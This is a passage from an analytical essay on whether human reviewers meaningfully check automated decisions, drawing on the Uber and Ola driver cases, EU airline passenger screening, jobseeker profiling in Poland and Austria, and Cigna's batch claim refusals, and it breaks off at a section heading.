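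Uber stated, without contradiction, that it had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible, so the driver lost both the Article 22 claim and the request for an explanation. This was also the driver whose dismissal message described the alleged conduct.

An interview is good evidence that the reviewer could get information the software lacked, such as why the car kept stopping. It is weaker evidence that the reviewer had the authority to overrule the flag, because an interviewer might listen to the driver and still have to follow it. On Wagner's list, an interview improves the reviewer's information but leaves their agency in doubt.

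Uber's protocols have a similar weakness. They required reviewers to consider other facts, but that doesn't show which facts the reviewers had about these drivers. The most direct evidence would have been a record of flags that the team had investigated and rejected, preferably with reasons. The court also took into account that the team was based in Kraków. That seems a poor test by itself, because a reviewer in Poland can telephone a driver in London, and working in the same city doesn't ensure that a reviewer will examine a flag properly.

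*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) draws on earlier research to set out a fuller test. The reviewer must be able to understand the software's output, have the power to hear the person affected, and be able to reach a different conclusion. Mike thinks Uber's reviewers plainly failed this test, which goes further than finding that proof was missing. Mike also cites legal scholar Claudio Sarra's stricter proposal that the company must show that a human intervened in the individual case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Read literally, this would classify every correct confirmation of fraud as solely automated. It makes more sense to ask whether the reviewer could have altered the outcome.

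Criteria for the reviewers also matter. In 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority assessed a university's plan to use exam software that scored students' likelihood of cheating from webcam footage. Professors would have made the final decision, but they had no guidance on how to interpret the scores, so the authority concluded that they might routinely validate the software's results. Uber did give its reviewers protocols, which counts in its favour if the protocols helped them to disagree with a flag and not just to process it.

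### Rides, ratings and deductions

The drivers also challenged decisions that no employee reviewed. Because human involvement was not at issue, the parties mainly disputed whether these decisions affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The table shows where the two courts differed.

| Decision | District Court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent closure of an Uber account for fraud | Human decision | Solely automated for three drivers, human intervention for one |
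| Allocation of rides | Drivers had not shown a significant effect | Automated decision |
| Ola's fraud detection | Drivers had not shown a significant effect | Automated decision, in the form of a fraud probability score |
| Driver ratings | Drivers may see individual scores, not just an average | Automated decision |

The Court of Appeal also counted Uber's calculation of prices as automated decision-making, according to Biber.

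The drivers had already succeeded on fare deductions in 2021. When Ola's system classified a ride as invalid, it imposed a financial penalty on the driver. The District Court held that this significantly affected drivers because it changed their rights under their contract with Ola. It ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a European court had recognised a right to an explanation of an automated decision under the GDPR.

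Mike tries to explain the difference between missing one ride, which leaves a driver's standing intact, and a fine or a downgrade, which is a judgment about the driver and affects future work. The distinction is useful, but it fits the 2021 rulings better than the appeal, in which ride allocation did count. It also understates how allocation affects drivers over time, since a driver whom the system regularly places behind others loses income even if nobody has formally downgraded them.

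In a new collective claim listed by Rechtspraak, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the foundation alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention.

### The explanation Uber did not give

On appeal, the court ruled that the three drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind their dismissals. According to Metikoš's Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court found a complete refusal neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect those secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

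But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions, so the fourth driver did not get an explanation. Metikoš criticised that reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human makes in the end. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

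In October 2023 the District Court held that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors that led to the dismissals. Uber again argued that the decisions were not automated, an argument the appeal court had already rejected. The penalties for non-compliance had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day. The judge refused to cap them and suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business worked.

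### The fine of 2026

A complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for taking automated decisions about drivers. The French authority, CNIL, cooperated in the case and summarised the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated others because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

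The fine concerned temporary fraud blocks and deactivations for low ratings, in which the authority found no human involvement. It did not cover the permanent closures for fraud that employees in Kraków reviewed, although it is sometimes cited as a warning against rubber-stamping. In 2021 the District Court had treated temporary blocks as reversible and therefore not significant enough for Article 22, but the authority later considered them significant because a blocked driver cannot work or earn through the platform.

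Uber is appealing and calls the amount disproportionate. It also says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation, as Hennis reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026). The authority says the violations have stopped. In both the court cases and the fine, the company, not the individual reviewers, had to answer for the decisions. That is a better outcome for the reviewers than Wagner feared, though it doesn't show how Uber treats an employee who wrongly clears a fraudulent driver.

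### The Platform Work Directive

In the Amsterdam cases, judges had to work out afterwards whether a human had really decided. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) instead requires a human decision from the start. According to Linklaters' *The EU Platform Work Directive*, the directive requires every member state to introduce a rebuttable presumption of employment by December 2026, so the platform has to disprove an employment relationship. The directive's rules on automated management also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

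Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. The requirement covers suspensions such as the temporary blocks that Uber's software imposed by itself. Platforms may still let software allocate rides and set prices.

The same article requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing that job. This protection addresses the career risk that the German lending study identified.

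The directive still leaves room for quasi-automation. It gives these powers and protections to the people who oversee and evaluate the systems, and a platform might argue that the employee who closes an account has a different job. It also doesn't specify how much thought a person must give a case before the decision counts as theirs. Uber could say that two people in Kraków had taken every one of its permanent fraud decisions. A court would probably reject a reading of Article 10 that one click could satisfy, but it would have to ask the same questions about evidence as the Court of Appeal did.

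The greater change may be in Article 11, which covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports. Workers can ask for an explanation of any such decision and speak to a contact person with the authority to discuss it. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Because these rights also cover decisions that software only supports, a platform cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer. The fourth Uber driver, who lost the right to an explanation because of an interview, would have had that right under Article 11.

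Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Where a state has missed that date, drivers generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company and still have to rely on Article 22. The directive covers only platform work performed in the EU, so it does not apply to drivers in Britain, whose claims produced much of the Amsterdam case law.

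## Border searches of passengers picked out by an algorithm

Wagner used border searches as one of three examples of quasi-automation. However, when police use software to select air passengers for checks, EU law requires a person to review every match and the authorities to document that review. This rule is stricter than the one Uber worked under, and Uber lost to three drivers on appeal largely because it could not show what its reviewers in Kraków had done. The European Commission and the German government have also published figures on how many passenger matches reviewers reject.

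When an algorithm picks out a passenger, an analyst in an office reviews the match, often before the plane takes off, and an officer at the airport stops the passenger. Wagner wrote about the officer, but the duty to review matches and the published figures mainly concern the analyst.

### How a booking becomes a match

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking. It can include the itinerary, contact details, payment method, travel agent, seat and baggage. The European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) points out that passengers supply this information and nobody verifies it.

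Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681*, known as the PNR Directive, airlines send passenger name records to a national Passenger Information Unit 24 to 48 hours before departure. The unit's software may then use two methods to look for people who could be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

One way to check passenger records is to compare them with databases of wanted people and objects, such as stolen passports. The other is to apply "pre-determined criteria", which are rules describing suspicious travel. A rule might pick out passengers who fly a route that drug traffickers favour, buy the ticket at the last moment and pay in cash. Another might pick out passengers whose luggage doesn't suit the length of their stay.

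Such rules can flag people the police have never heard of, which is why the European Commission considers them valuable. But their matches are harder to review than name matches. If the software has confused a passenger with a wanted person of the same name, a date of birth can reveal the mistake. When a rule flags a passenger who did pay cash for a last-minute ticket, the match is accurate, and the reviewer has to judge whether it is grounds for suspicion.

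### From the match to the gate

Suppose a man called Thomas Becker books a flight from Istanbul to Frankfurt while the German police are looking for a different Thomas Becker. The airline sends his record to the Passenger Information Unit at the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). The software compares it with police databases, finds the matching name and reports what the unit calls a technical hit.

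An employee of the unit then checks the hit by hand, with access to the passenger's personal data, according to *EU PNR directive* (2022). *Passenger data at German police* (2021) explains that false matches often result from similar spellings and that many records lack a date of birth. The employee may therefore have to compare other details, such as an address or telephone number. If these details show that the passenger is the wrong Becker, the case ends and he probably never learns of the match.

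If the reviewer confirms the match, a control centre inside the unit informs the Federal Police or customs, whose officers look for Becker at the airport. Their next step depends largely on the alert. It may call for an arrest, an open check, covert observation or a refusal of entry, or the police may only want to know where he lives.

An officer who acts on an arrest warrant has little choice, but that is because people decided to look for the passenger before he booked his flight, not because of the software. When a passenger merely fits a travel pattern, nobody has already decided to look for that individual, so it matters much more whether the officer is free to ignore the match.

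### Why the officer may have no real choice

Wagner argued that officers can in theory do whatever they want, but in practice end up doing what the algorithm suggests. One reason is that they have little time. Frontex, the EU's border agency, has said that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner thought guards were unlikely to have much longer to assess a computer's recommendation. He also thought an officer was very unlikely to fail to follow up an individual lead.

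His most interesting reason is that the searches also test the model. The police have a hypothesis about which passengers are likely to be criminals, and they need to know when it is wrong as well as when it is right, so even a search that finds nothing is useful. An officer who let harmless-looking passengers go would remove the very cases that might show that the model is wrong.

The police who run the system have more control than the officer at the gate. They might add a variable such as "ticket paid in cash" and see whether they catch 14 drug smugglers in a day instead of six. But they make such changes after the searches, so the changes don't help an officer who doubts a particular match. Wagner added that this officer is personally liable for mistakes, while the software's developers are not.

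The evidence for these claims was thin. The 12-second figure describes an ordinary border check, not the handling of a passenger whose name the police may have had since the day before. Wagner supported the claim that officers follow every lead by citing an article on predictive policing and conversations with unnamed people who knew the subject. His statement about liability also rested on conversations with people who were introducing PNR systems in several EU countries or had helped negotiate PNR agreements. These people were well placed to know, but readers can't check what they said or which countries they had in mind. Wagner gave no figures on how often officers ignored a match.

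The European Commission found in 2020 that police in some member states gave the Passenger Information Units little feedback on the matches the units sent them, citing confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations. The units' staff wanted this feedback to improve the matching. This weakens the argument about testing, because without feedback the units learn nothing from a fruitless search, although the police may still learn from it.

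### What the review must involve

Wagner did not discuss the analyst's review, although the PNR Directive already required it. Article 6(5) requires every positive match to be "individually reviewed by non-automated means". Under Article 6(6), the unit may pass a match to the police only after this review and only case by case. Article 7(6) forbids the police to rely only on automated processing for a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone or significantly affects them.

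Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover police work of this kind. Its counterpart, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, also prohibits solely automated decisions but sets lower standards of transparency, according to *When Is a Decision Automated* (Palmiotto, 2024).

The Court of Justice of the EU (2022) upheld the PNR Directive but interpreted it narrowly in Case C-817/19, which the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains had brought against Belgium's Council of Ministers. On that interpretation, a reviewer's single click does not count as review by "non-automated means". In paragraph 124, the Court said that because the system produces so many false matches, its suitability essentially depends on the human check working properly.

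Reviewers therefore need clear and objective criteria. They must check whether the match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software's result is discriminatory. Under paragraph 204, the unit may not forward a match that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion. It must also document each review so that others can check whether it was lawful. Uber lacked this kind of evidence. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's result (paragraph 208).

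This is more demanding than the Article 29 Working Party's test, and it is binding. It doesn't set a minimum time for each case, although the Court said the units must have enough staff and resources for their reviews.

The Court also limited the software, partly to protect the review. Paragraph 194 excludes self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention. It might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, and the human review could become pointless. Passenger Information Units may compare passengers only with databases of wanted people and objects. Wagner had described a system that estimated each passenger's probability of being a criminal, partly from social media data bought from private companies. After the ruling, the units could not use such bought data to screen passengers before a flight.

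The judgment also requires the police to make sure that the passenger concerned can understand how the criteria and programs work, so that the passenger can decide whether to go to court. The police need not reveal the actual criteria at that stage. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, suggests that this requirement to inform passengers amounts to a duty to notify them of positive matches. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

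### How many matches reviewers discard

According to paragraph 106 of the judgment, at least five out of six people whom the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court took this from the European Commission's review. In the review's figures for 2018, the software flagged 0.25% of all passengers and reviewers confirmed 0.04% of all passengers, so they discarded about 84% of the matches. In 2019 the figures were 0.59% and 0.11%, so they discarded about 81%. Five out of six is 83%, so "at least" is slightly too strong for 2019.

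More recent figures for Germany come from two replies by the federal government (Bundesregierung) to questions from members of parliament. *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) contains the figures for 2024, and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) contains those for 2025.

| | Matches | Confirmed after review | Share discarded |
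|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 81% |
| Germany, 2019 | 111,588 | 1,960 | 98% |
| Germany, 2021 | About 108,000 | Not stated | 88% |
| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 | 89,982 | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 | 100,406 | 59% |

The fall since 2019 may reflect a change in counting rather than better software or less strict reviewers. The government's recent figures count cases, and one case can contain several hits for the same passenger and flight. The older figures appear to count individual hits or people.

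Even so, the reviewers are not rubber-stamping the software's matches. They discard more than half of them, which shows that they have the authority to reject a match and regularly use it. This meets the last of Wagner's seven criteria.

Staffing figures support the same conclusion. The German unit had 100 posts in June 2026, all filled. If only a quarter of these employees reviewed matches, each would have had about 45 cases per working day in 2025, or nearly 11 minutes per case. This is a rough estimate, since the government does not say how many employees review matches, but it is much longer than the invented lender's 72 seconds.

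The figures give much less information about matches with travel patterns, which are the closest to Wagner's example. The Bundesregierung reports only 4,615 such cases in 2025, under 2% of the total, and doesn't say how many of them the unit forwarded. Reviewers could have confirmed or rejected all of them without contradicting the published total. Most of the rejections must therefore concern database matches, where the reviewer may only need to notice that two people share a name. That takes work, but it is easier than deciding whether an unusual route and a cash payment justify suspicion.

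The unit nonetheless uses patterns regularly. In October 2025 it was running 83 patterns, according to the German government: 53 for the Federal Police, 27 for customs and three for the BKA. The oldest had been active since December 2021.

### What happens after the unit forwards a match

There is no comparable discard rate for the officers at the airport. The German government lists 12,819 cases in 2025 in which officers found the passenger, confirmed that this was the person they wanted, and took action. Their actions included 5,408 open checks and 1,556 arrests. The list leaves out passengers who turned out to be the wrong person and any whom an officer decided not to stop. Another 76,204 of the forwarded matches concerned wanted objects, and the government has not evaluated what officers did about them.

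Wagner may be right that officers search everyone they are told to search, but the process is not quasi-automated if the analyst has already weighed the case properly. Under the PNR Directive, the analyst's unit forwards matches for "further examination", and an officer who always carries out that examination is then acting on a colleague's judgment as well as the software's output. But if the analyst only checked the name and the officer only followed the instruction, nobody has considered whether the suspicion is reasonable.

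The division of work also makes it harder to say who should answer for a mistake. The Court of Justice of the EU requires the police to ensure that both the automated processing and the individual review were lawful. A police force can do that, but an officer at a gate can't inspect the matching criteria or the analyst's notes. If Wagner's contacts were right about personal liability, the officer could be held liable for an error made in the unit. Passengers have a right to compensation under the directive, so they at least don't have to prove that the officer was at fault.

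The European Commission gives further checks on arrival or departure as an example of an adverse effect that requires human intervention. For air passengers in the EU, this weakens the objection that choosing whom to check is not a decision about that person. The British Home Office defended its visa software with a similar argument, as Palmiotto recounts. From 2015 to 2020 the software sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined higher-risk applicants more closely. The Home Office said that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them, but it agreed to stop using the tool before a court could hear the case.

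Two EU regulations from 2025 will change the data that reviewers see. Airlines will have to use a central EU router to send identity data collected during boarding, partly so that the authorities can verify the booking records. This should give reviewers more reliable dates of birth and fewer namesakes to weed out. The router was still under development in June 2026, according to the German government. Once it works, reviewers should discard a smaller share of matches even if they are as careful as before, so it will be harder to tell from that share alone whether they are still checking.

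## Jobseekers scored by employment offices in Poland and Austria

Counsellors in Polish job centres could overrule the software that sorted unemployed people into groups, which determined what help they could get. They are usually reported to have done so in under 1% of cases. By comparison, German analysts discard more than half of the passenger matches they review. Austria's employment service built a system similar to Poland's and told its counsellors to use their own judgement. Austrian courts then spent five years considering whether such instructions are enough for a decision to count as human.

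### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Poland's labour ministry introduced its scoring system in May 2014, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. A statute that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal later reviewed required job centres to set a "profile of assistance" for every unemployed person promptly after registration. The profile determined what help the person could receive.

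According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software calculated the profile from scored standard answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from the job centre's records, which covered age, sex, education and work experience, languages, disability, length of unemployment and past failures to cooperate, such as missed appointments. A counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and entered the answers.

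According to HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*, these questions had fixed sets of answers, although they sounded open-ended. For example, "What is the main obstacle to returning to work?" had 22 possible answers. If a jobseeker had a sick parent, no car and little experience, the counsellor had to decide which was the main obstacle, and the choice could affect the score.

Profile I was for people who scored as most ready for work, about 2% of the unemployed. They could use job placement, and some other services if there was a good reason. Profile II covered 65% and gave access to the widest range of help, including vocational counselling, training and subsidised jobs, but people who did not cooperate could lose all their entitlements. The remaining 33%, in profile III, did not have to look for work but could not use most programmes.

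The ministry had a reasonable case for standardising these choices. Money was short, and in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in any programme. About 90% of the registered unemployed belonged to groups that the law treated as a priority, so it gave counsellors little guidance in choosing among them. Two people in similar situations could get very different help depending on who interviewed them.

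Critics doubted that the scoring was any fairer. According to Privacy International, the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, objected that the criteria led to discrimination and were not transparent. Jobseekers did not know how the system worked or what their answers would lead to, according to HIIG, and they had no right to appeal against their profile.

### Why counsellors rarely changed the profile

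Formally, the software was only advisory. A counsellor could change a jobseeker's profile, but the software recorded the change and the counsellor was expected to enter a justification. HIIG also describes rules that made profiles difficult to change.

If the usual figure is right, job centres changed fewer than ten of every 1,000 profiling results. That figure may understate the counsellors' influence, because they also entered the interview answers. A counsellor who had learned which answers led to which profile could have steered the score without overriding it.

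Counsellors may have changed so few profiles because they usually agreed with the software. But many job centre staff complained that profiling stopped them from working effectively, because each profile allowed only a closed list of services. Although this complaint was more about the limits on services than the scores, a counsellor who thought someone in profile III needed training had an obvious reason to move that person to profile II.

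Much of the earlier research on human oversight focused on people's tendency to rely too heavily on machines. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish counsellors, found that policy, the organisation of the job centres, professionalism and the technology also shaped how they supervised the algorithm. The logged changes and typed justifications are plausible examples of the technology's influence. Scarce funding probably mattered too, because moving someone to profile II gave them access to programmes that might have no free places.

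In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that leaving the method of profiling to a ministerial regulation, as the statute did, breached the constitution's standards for data protection. The government therefore withdrew profiling in 2019. The ruling concerned who may make the rules for processing people's data, so it did not settle whether the counsellors had really been deciding.

### The Austrian model

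Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing its own model in 2016. It called the model the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), but most people know it as the AMS algorithm. A pilot began at the end of 2018, and the AMS planned to make the model compulsory for its counsellors from January 2021.

According to a 2023 judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*), AMAS estimated how likely a jobseeker was to work a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten inputs: age group, gender, country group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, career history, the regional labour market and how long the AMS had been handling the case.

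The probability placed the jobseeker in one of three groups. The table uses the thresholds from the model the AMS presented in 2018. The description of the support comes from PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

| Prospects | Threshold | Support |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Quick placement in a job |
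| Medium | Everyone else | Intensive support from the full range of services |
| Low | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within 24 months | 90–95% of support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

Like the Polish ministry, the AMS favoured the middle group, which was to receive most of the funding, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. But a low score in Austria excluded jobseekers from far fewer programmes than profile III did in Poland. The International adds that counsellors would still have made the final decision on matters such as an expensive course for skilled workers.

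The model left out motivation, addiction, debts, housing and much else that a counsellor might notice. Its education scale had only three levels, the highest being a school-leaving diploma, so a doctorate counted for no more than that diploma. Suppose the model gives a chemist with a doctorate, aged 56 and out of work for a year, a 24% chance. A counsellor who knows that local laboratories are hiring should move the chemist up a group.

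The AMS's guidelines instructed counsellors to discuss the result with the jobseeker in an interview and use it as a starting point for assessing the person's prospects. If the jobseeker disagreed with the counsellor's assessment, the counsellor had to record the disagreement in the support agreement.

### From the 2020 ban to the 2025 ruling

On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the AMS from using the model from the following January, unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that the employment service's statute described its general tasks but did not authorise profiling, which creates new information about people.

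It also considered AMAS to be automated decision-making under Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors, but said that these guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody could review compliance with them, so a decision might still rest on the score alone in individual cases.

The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It pointed out that the AMS was entitled to assess people's prospects from the same data without a computer, and that a human assessor also has to weigh one factor against another. The score was only a source of information, because the guidelines and training left the decision to the counsellors.

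The authority had warned that shorter consultations would lead counsellors to adopt the score routinely. The court treated this as a separate issue, reasoning that possible breaches by the people using a system do not make the system itself unlawful. If an office gives counsellors too little time and they accept the score, this reasoning makes the failure look like theirs, the shift of blame that worried Wagner. The court acknowledged that the AMS had a duty to prevent misuse but held that this duty was not part of the case.

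The data protection authority appealed. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It agreed that the employment service's statute allowed the AMS to use the data, including health data, to estimate people's prospects. But it set aside the 2020 ruling because the lower court had misunderstood Article 22.

Under SCHUFA, a score can itself be the decision if someone draws strongly on it. The Supreme Administrative Court therefore held that calculating the AMAS score is an automated decision if the score decisively determines the jobseeker's group and the grouping significantly affects that person. The court said in paragraph 80 that it did not matter that counsellors had the last word, since the lender had the last word in SCHUFA too.

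The Austrian court took SCHUFA further than the Court of Justice had, because the AMS both calculated the score and used it. The Austrian court applied the test to the counsellor instead of a lender. On that reasoning, a bank could not avoid the test by building its own scoring system.

Whether the score was decisive mattered a great deal, because no exception obviously applied to the AMS. Neither contract nor consent was at issue, and the court found nothing in the employment service's statute that authorised automated decisions. It left the lower court to examine whether another legal basis existed. If none did, a decisive score would be unlawful even if accurate.

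The Supreme Administrative Court could not say whether the score was decisive, because the lower court had not established what else counsellors would consider, how much weight it would have, or how they were supposed to use the result. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for a hearing.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land, it found that the counsellors' role was substantive, not merely formal. The court did not permit an ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

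The victory had little practical value. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said the ban had forced it to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, destroying work worth about €2.5 million. He saw the ruling as proof that the AMS had acted legally and criticised those who had prejudged it, but he ruled out reviving the project.

In June 2026, after the AMS system had ended, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) restated the same legal test in a case about credit scores and cited its AMS ruling.

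### Are instructions to staff enough?

In 2020 Austria's Federal Administrative Court thought that clear instructions and training were enough to leave the decision with counsellors. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed in 2023. It accepted that these measures might show that the grouping of jobseekers did not rest *exclusively* on the score, but said that the score could still be decisive. A counsellor can interview a jobseeker and consider the case, yet still follow the score almost every time.

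By 2025, AMS counsellors were authorised, and in some cases obliged, to depart from the score, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. They received an explanation of each classification. Each regional office had a representative who could check results that looked wrong and an ombudsman who handled jobseekers' complaints. The AMS also monitored how often counsellors changed the score, so that it could step in if a counsellor accepted every result without question.

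Monitoring is the most useful of these safeguards as evidence because a record of changes can help to show whether counsellors followed the guidelines in practice. However, PPC Land's account of the ruling gives no figures from the pilot. The court instead relied partly on there being "no indications" that counsellors would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls.

The data protection authority must therefore produce the indications. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal instead put the burden on the company, ruling against Uber because it had not shown what its reviewers contributed. The facts may explain part of the difference. Uber had already dismissed the drivers, while the AMS had never made its model compulsory, so the Austrian court had much less practice to examine. If Kopf is right about the deletion, the ban may also have destroyed some of the best evidence.

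The AMS's position is partly persuasive. A regulator can hardly stop a system before its launch and then demand proof of how thousands of consultations would have gone. The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, but almost no decision-support system could pass the test if that general tendency were enough to fail it.

The authority's side can reply, with good reason, that the GDPR requires a deployer to be able to demonstrate compliance with the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness. The Court of Justice repeated this in SCHUFA, in a passage the Austrian judges quoted. The AMS designed the system and ran the pilot, so it was far better placed than the authority to find out how counsellors behaved.

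A deployer should therefore have to show more than its training slides. It could ask a sample of counsellors to record their own assessments before seeing the score, then compare these with the groups they finally choose. If counsellors who first judged the chemist's prospects to be medium keep switching to low after seeing the 24% score, the score is probably decisive, regardless of their guidelines.

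The Polish experience supports asking for such evidence, because counsellors there also had formal permission to disagree, but it does not show that the Austrian safeguards would have failed. Both systems recorded changes. In Poland, counsellors had to justify each change they made, while in Austria the AMS said it would question counsellors who never made any. Recording changes can therefore discourage or encourage overrides, depending on which counsellors have to explain themselves.

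Future systems may be harder to explain. AMAS used regression, a fairly simple statistical method, and Kopf said a developer today would probably use AI instead. Counsellors can correct a score more easily if they can see that it ignores a doctorate. A more complex model might take the doctorate into account but make its other mistakes harder to spot.

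## Doctors who sign insurers' batch refusals: Cigna in the United States

There is much more evidence about how reviewers worked at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, than about the Austrian counsellors. Reporters obtained internal records of how many refusals Cigna's doctors signed and how long they spent on each, which was 1.2 seconds on average.

### Why an insurer needs a doctor's signature

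American insurers generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary". In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer, known as a medical director, must review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that they expected medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use their own expertise.

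Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer can also promise plan members that a medical director will make these decisions.

The insurer adds a doctor to satisfy a rule that forbids refusals without a clinician, whereas the invented lender adds a reviewer to escape the rules on automated decisions. Article 22 lets a lender automate openly if it meets certain conditions. An insurer in California cannot do this for medical refusals, so it must pay a doctor to consider the claim, pay the claim, or find a very cheap way to get a doctor's signature.

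### How PxDx works

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, developed it with his team. Muney told ProPublica that he had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare.

After treating a patient, the doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's software checks whether the diagnosis is on its list of accepted reasons for that procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.

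If it isn't, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, who signs the refusal along with many others. Former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records at this stage. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. The patient then gets a letter with a medical director's name on it.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these letters after a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was "not medically necessary", although it had confirmed the deficiency. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor looked at his case but upheld the refusal on the weak grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

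Muney said Cigna wanted the system because it had found that paying for cheap tests cost less than refusing them through the ordinary process. In that process, a nurse screens a claim before a medical director reviews it, and handling a refusal can cost a few hundred dollars.

Before adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that the change would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save it about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refused claim, which is less than an ordinary refusal costs, so the new refusals would save money only if nobody spent much time reviewing them.

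### What 1.2 seconds allows

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum based their report on internal company documents and interviews with former Cigna officials and doctors, some of whom spoke anonymously. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that rate, a doctor could refuse 3,000 claims an hour, and all 300,000 would take 100 hours. At five minutes per claim, they would take 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. The reviewer at the invented lender has 72 seconds per application, which is 60 times as long as Cigna's doctors had per claim.

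The doctors had little time for careful work, even if they spent longer than average on a few difficult cases. If they had signed 99% of the refusals instantly and spent all 100 hours on the rest, each of those 3,000 claims would still have received only two minutes.

A few people signed most of the refusals. A company spreadsheet listed 121,000 refusals by one medical director in January and February 2022, more than 80,000 by a second and more than 63,000 by a third. The first doctor's total comes to about 3,000 per working day. At 1.2 seconds each, they would have taken about 40 hours over the two months.

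The report doesn't explain how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds, and the former doctor's estimate of 50 refusals in 10 seconds works out at a fifth of a second each. There is also no figure for how often medical directors rejected the software's result. But Muney, who built the system, agreed with its critics on the main point. He said that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed PxDx refusals, and defended this as efficient.

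His defence has some merit. If a test helps only patients with certain diagnoses, a doctor who reads every file may seldom change the result, and that time costs money. But two former Cigna doctors said that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. The doctors could not have identified exceptions without opening the patients' files.

### Cigna's reply

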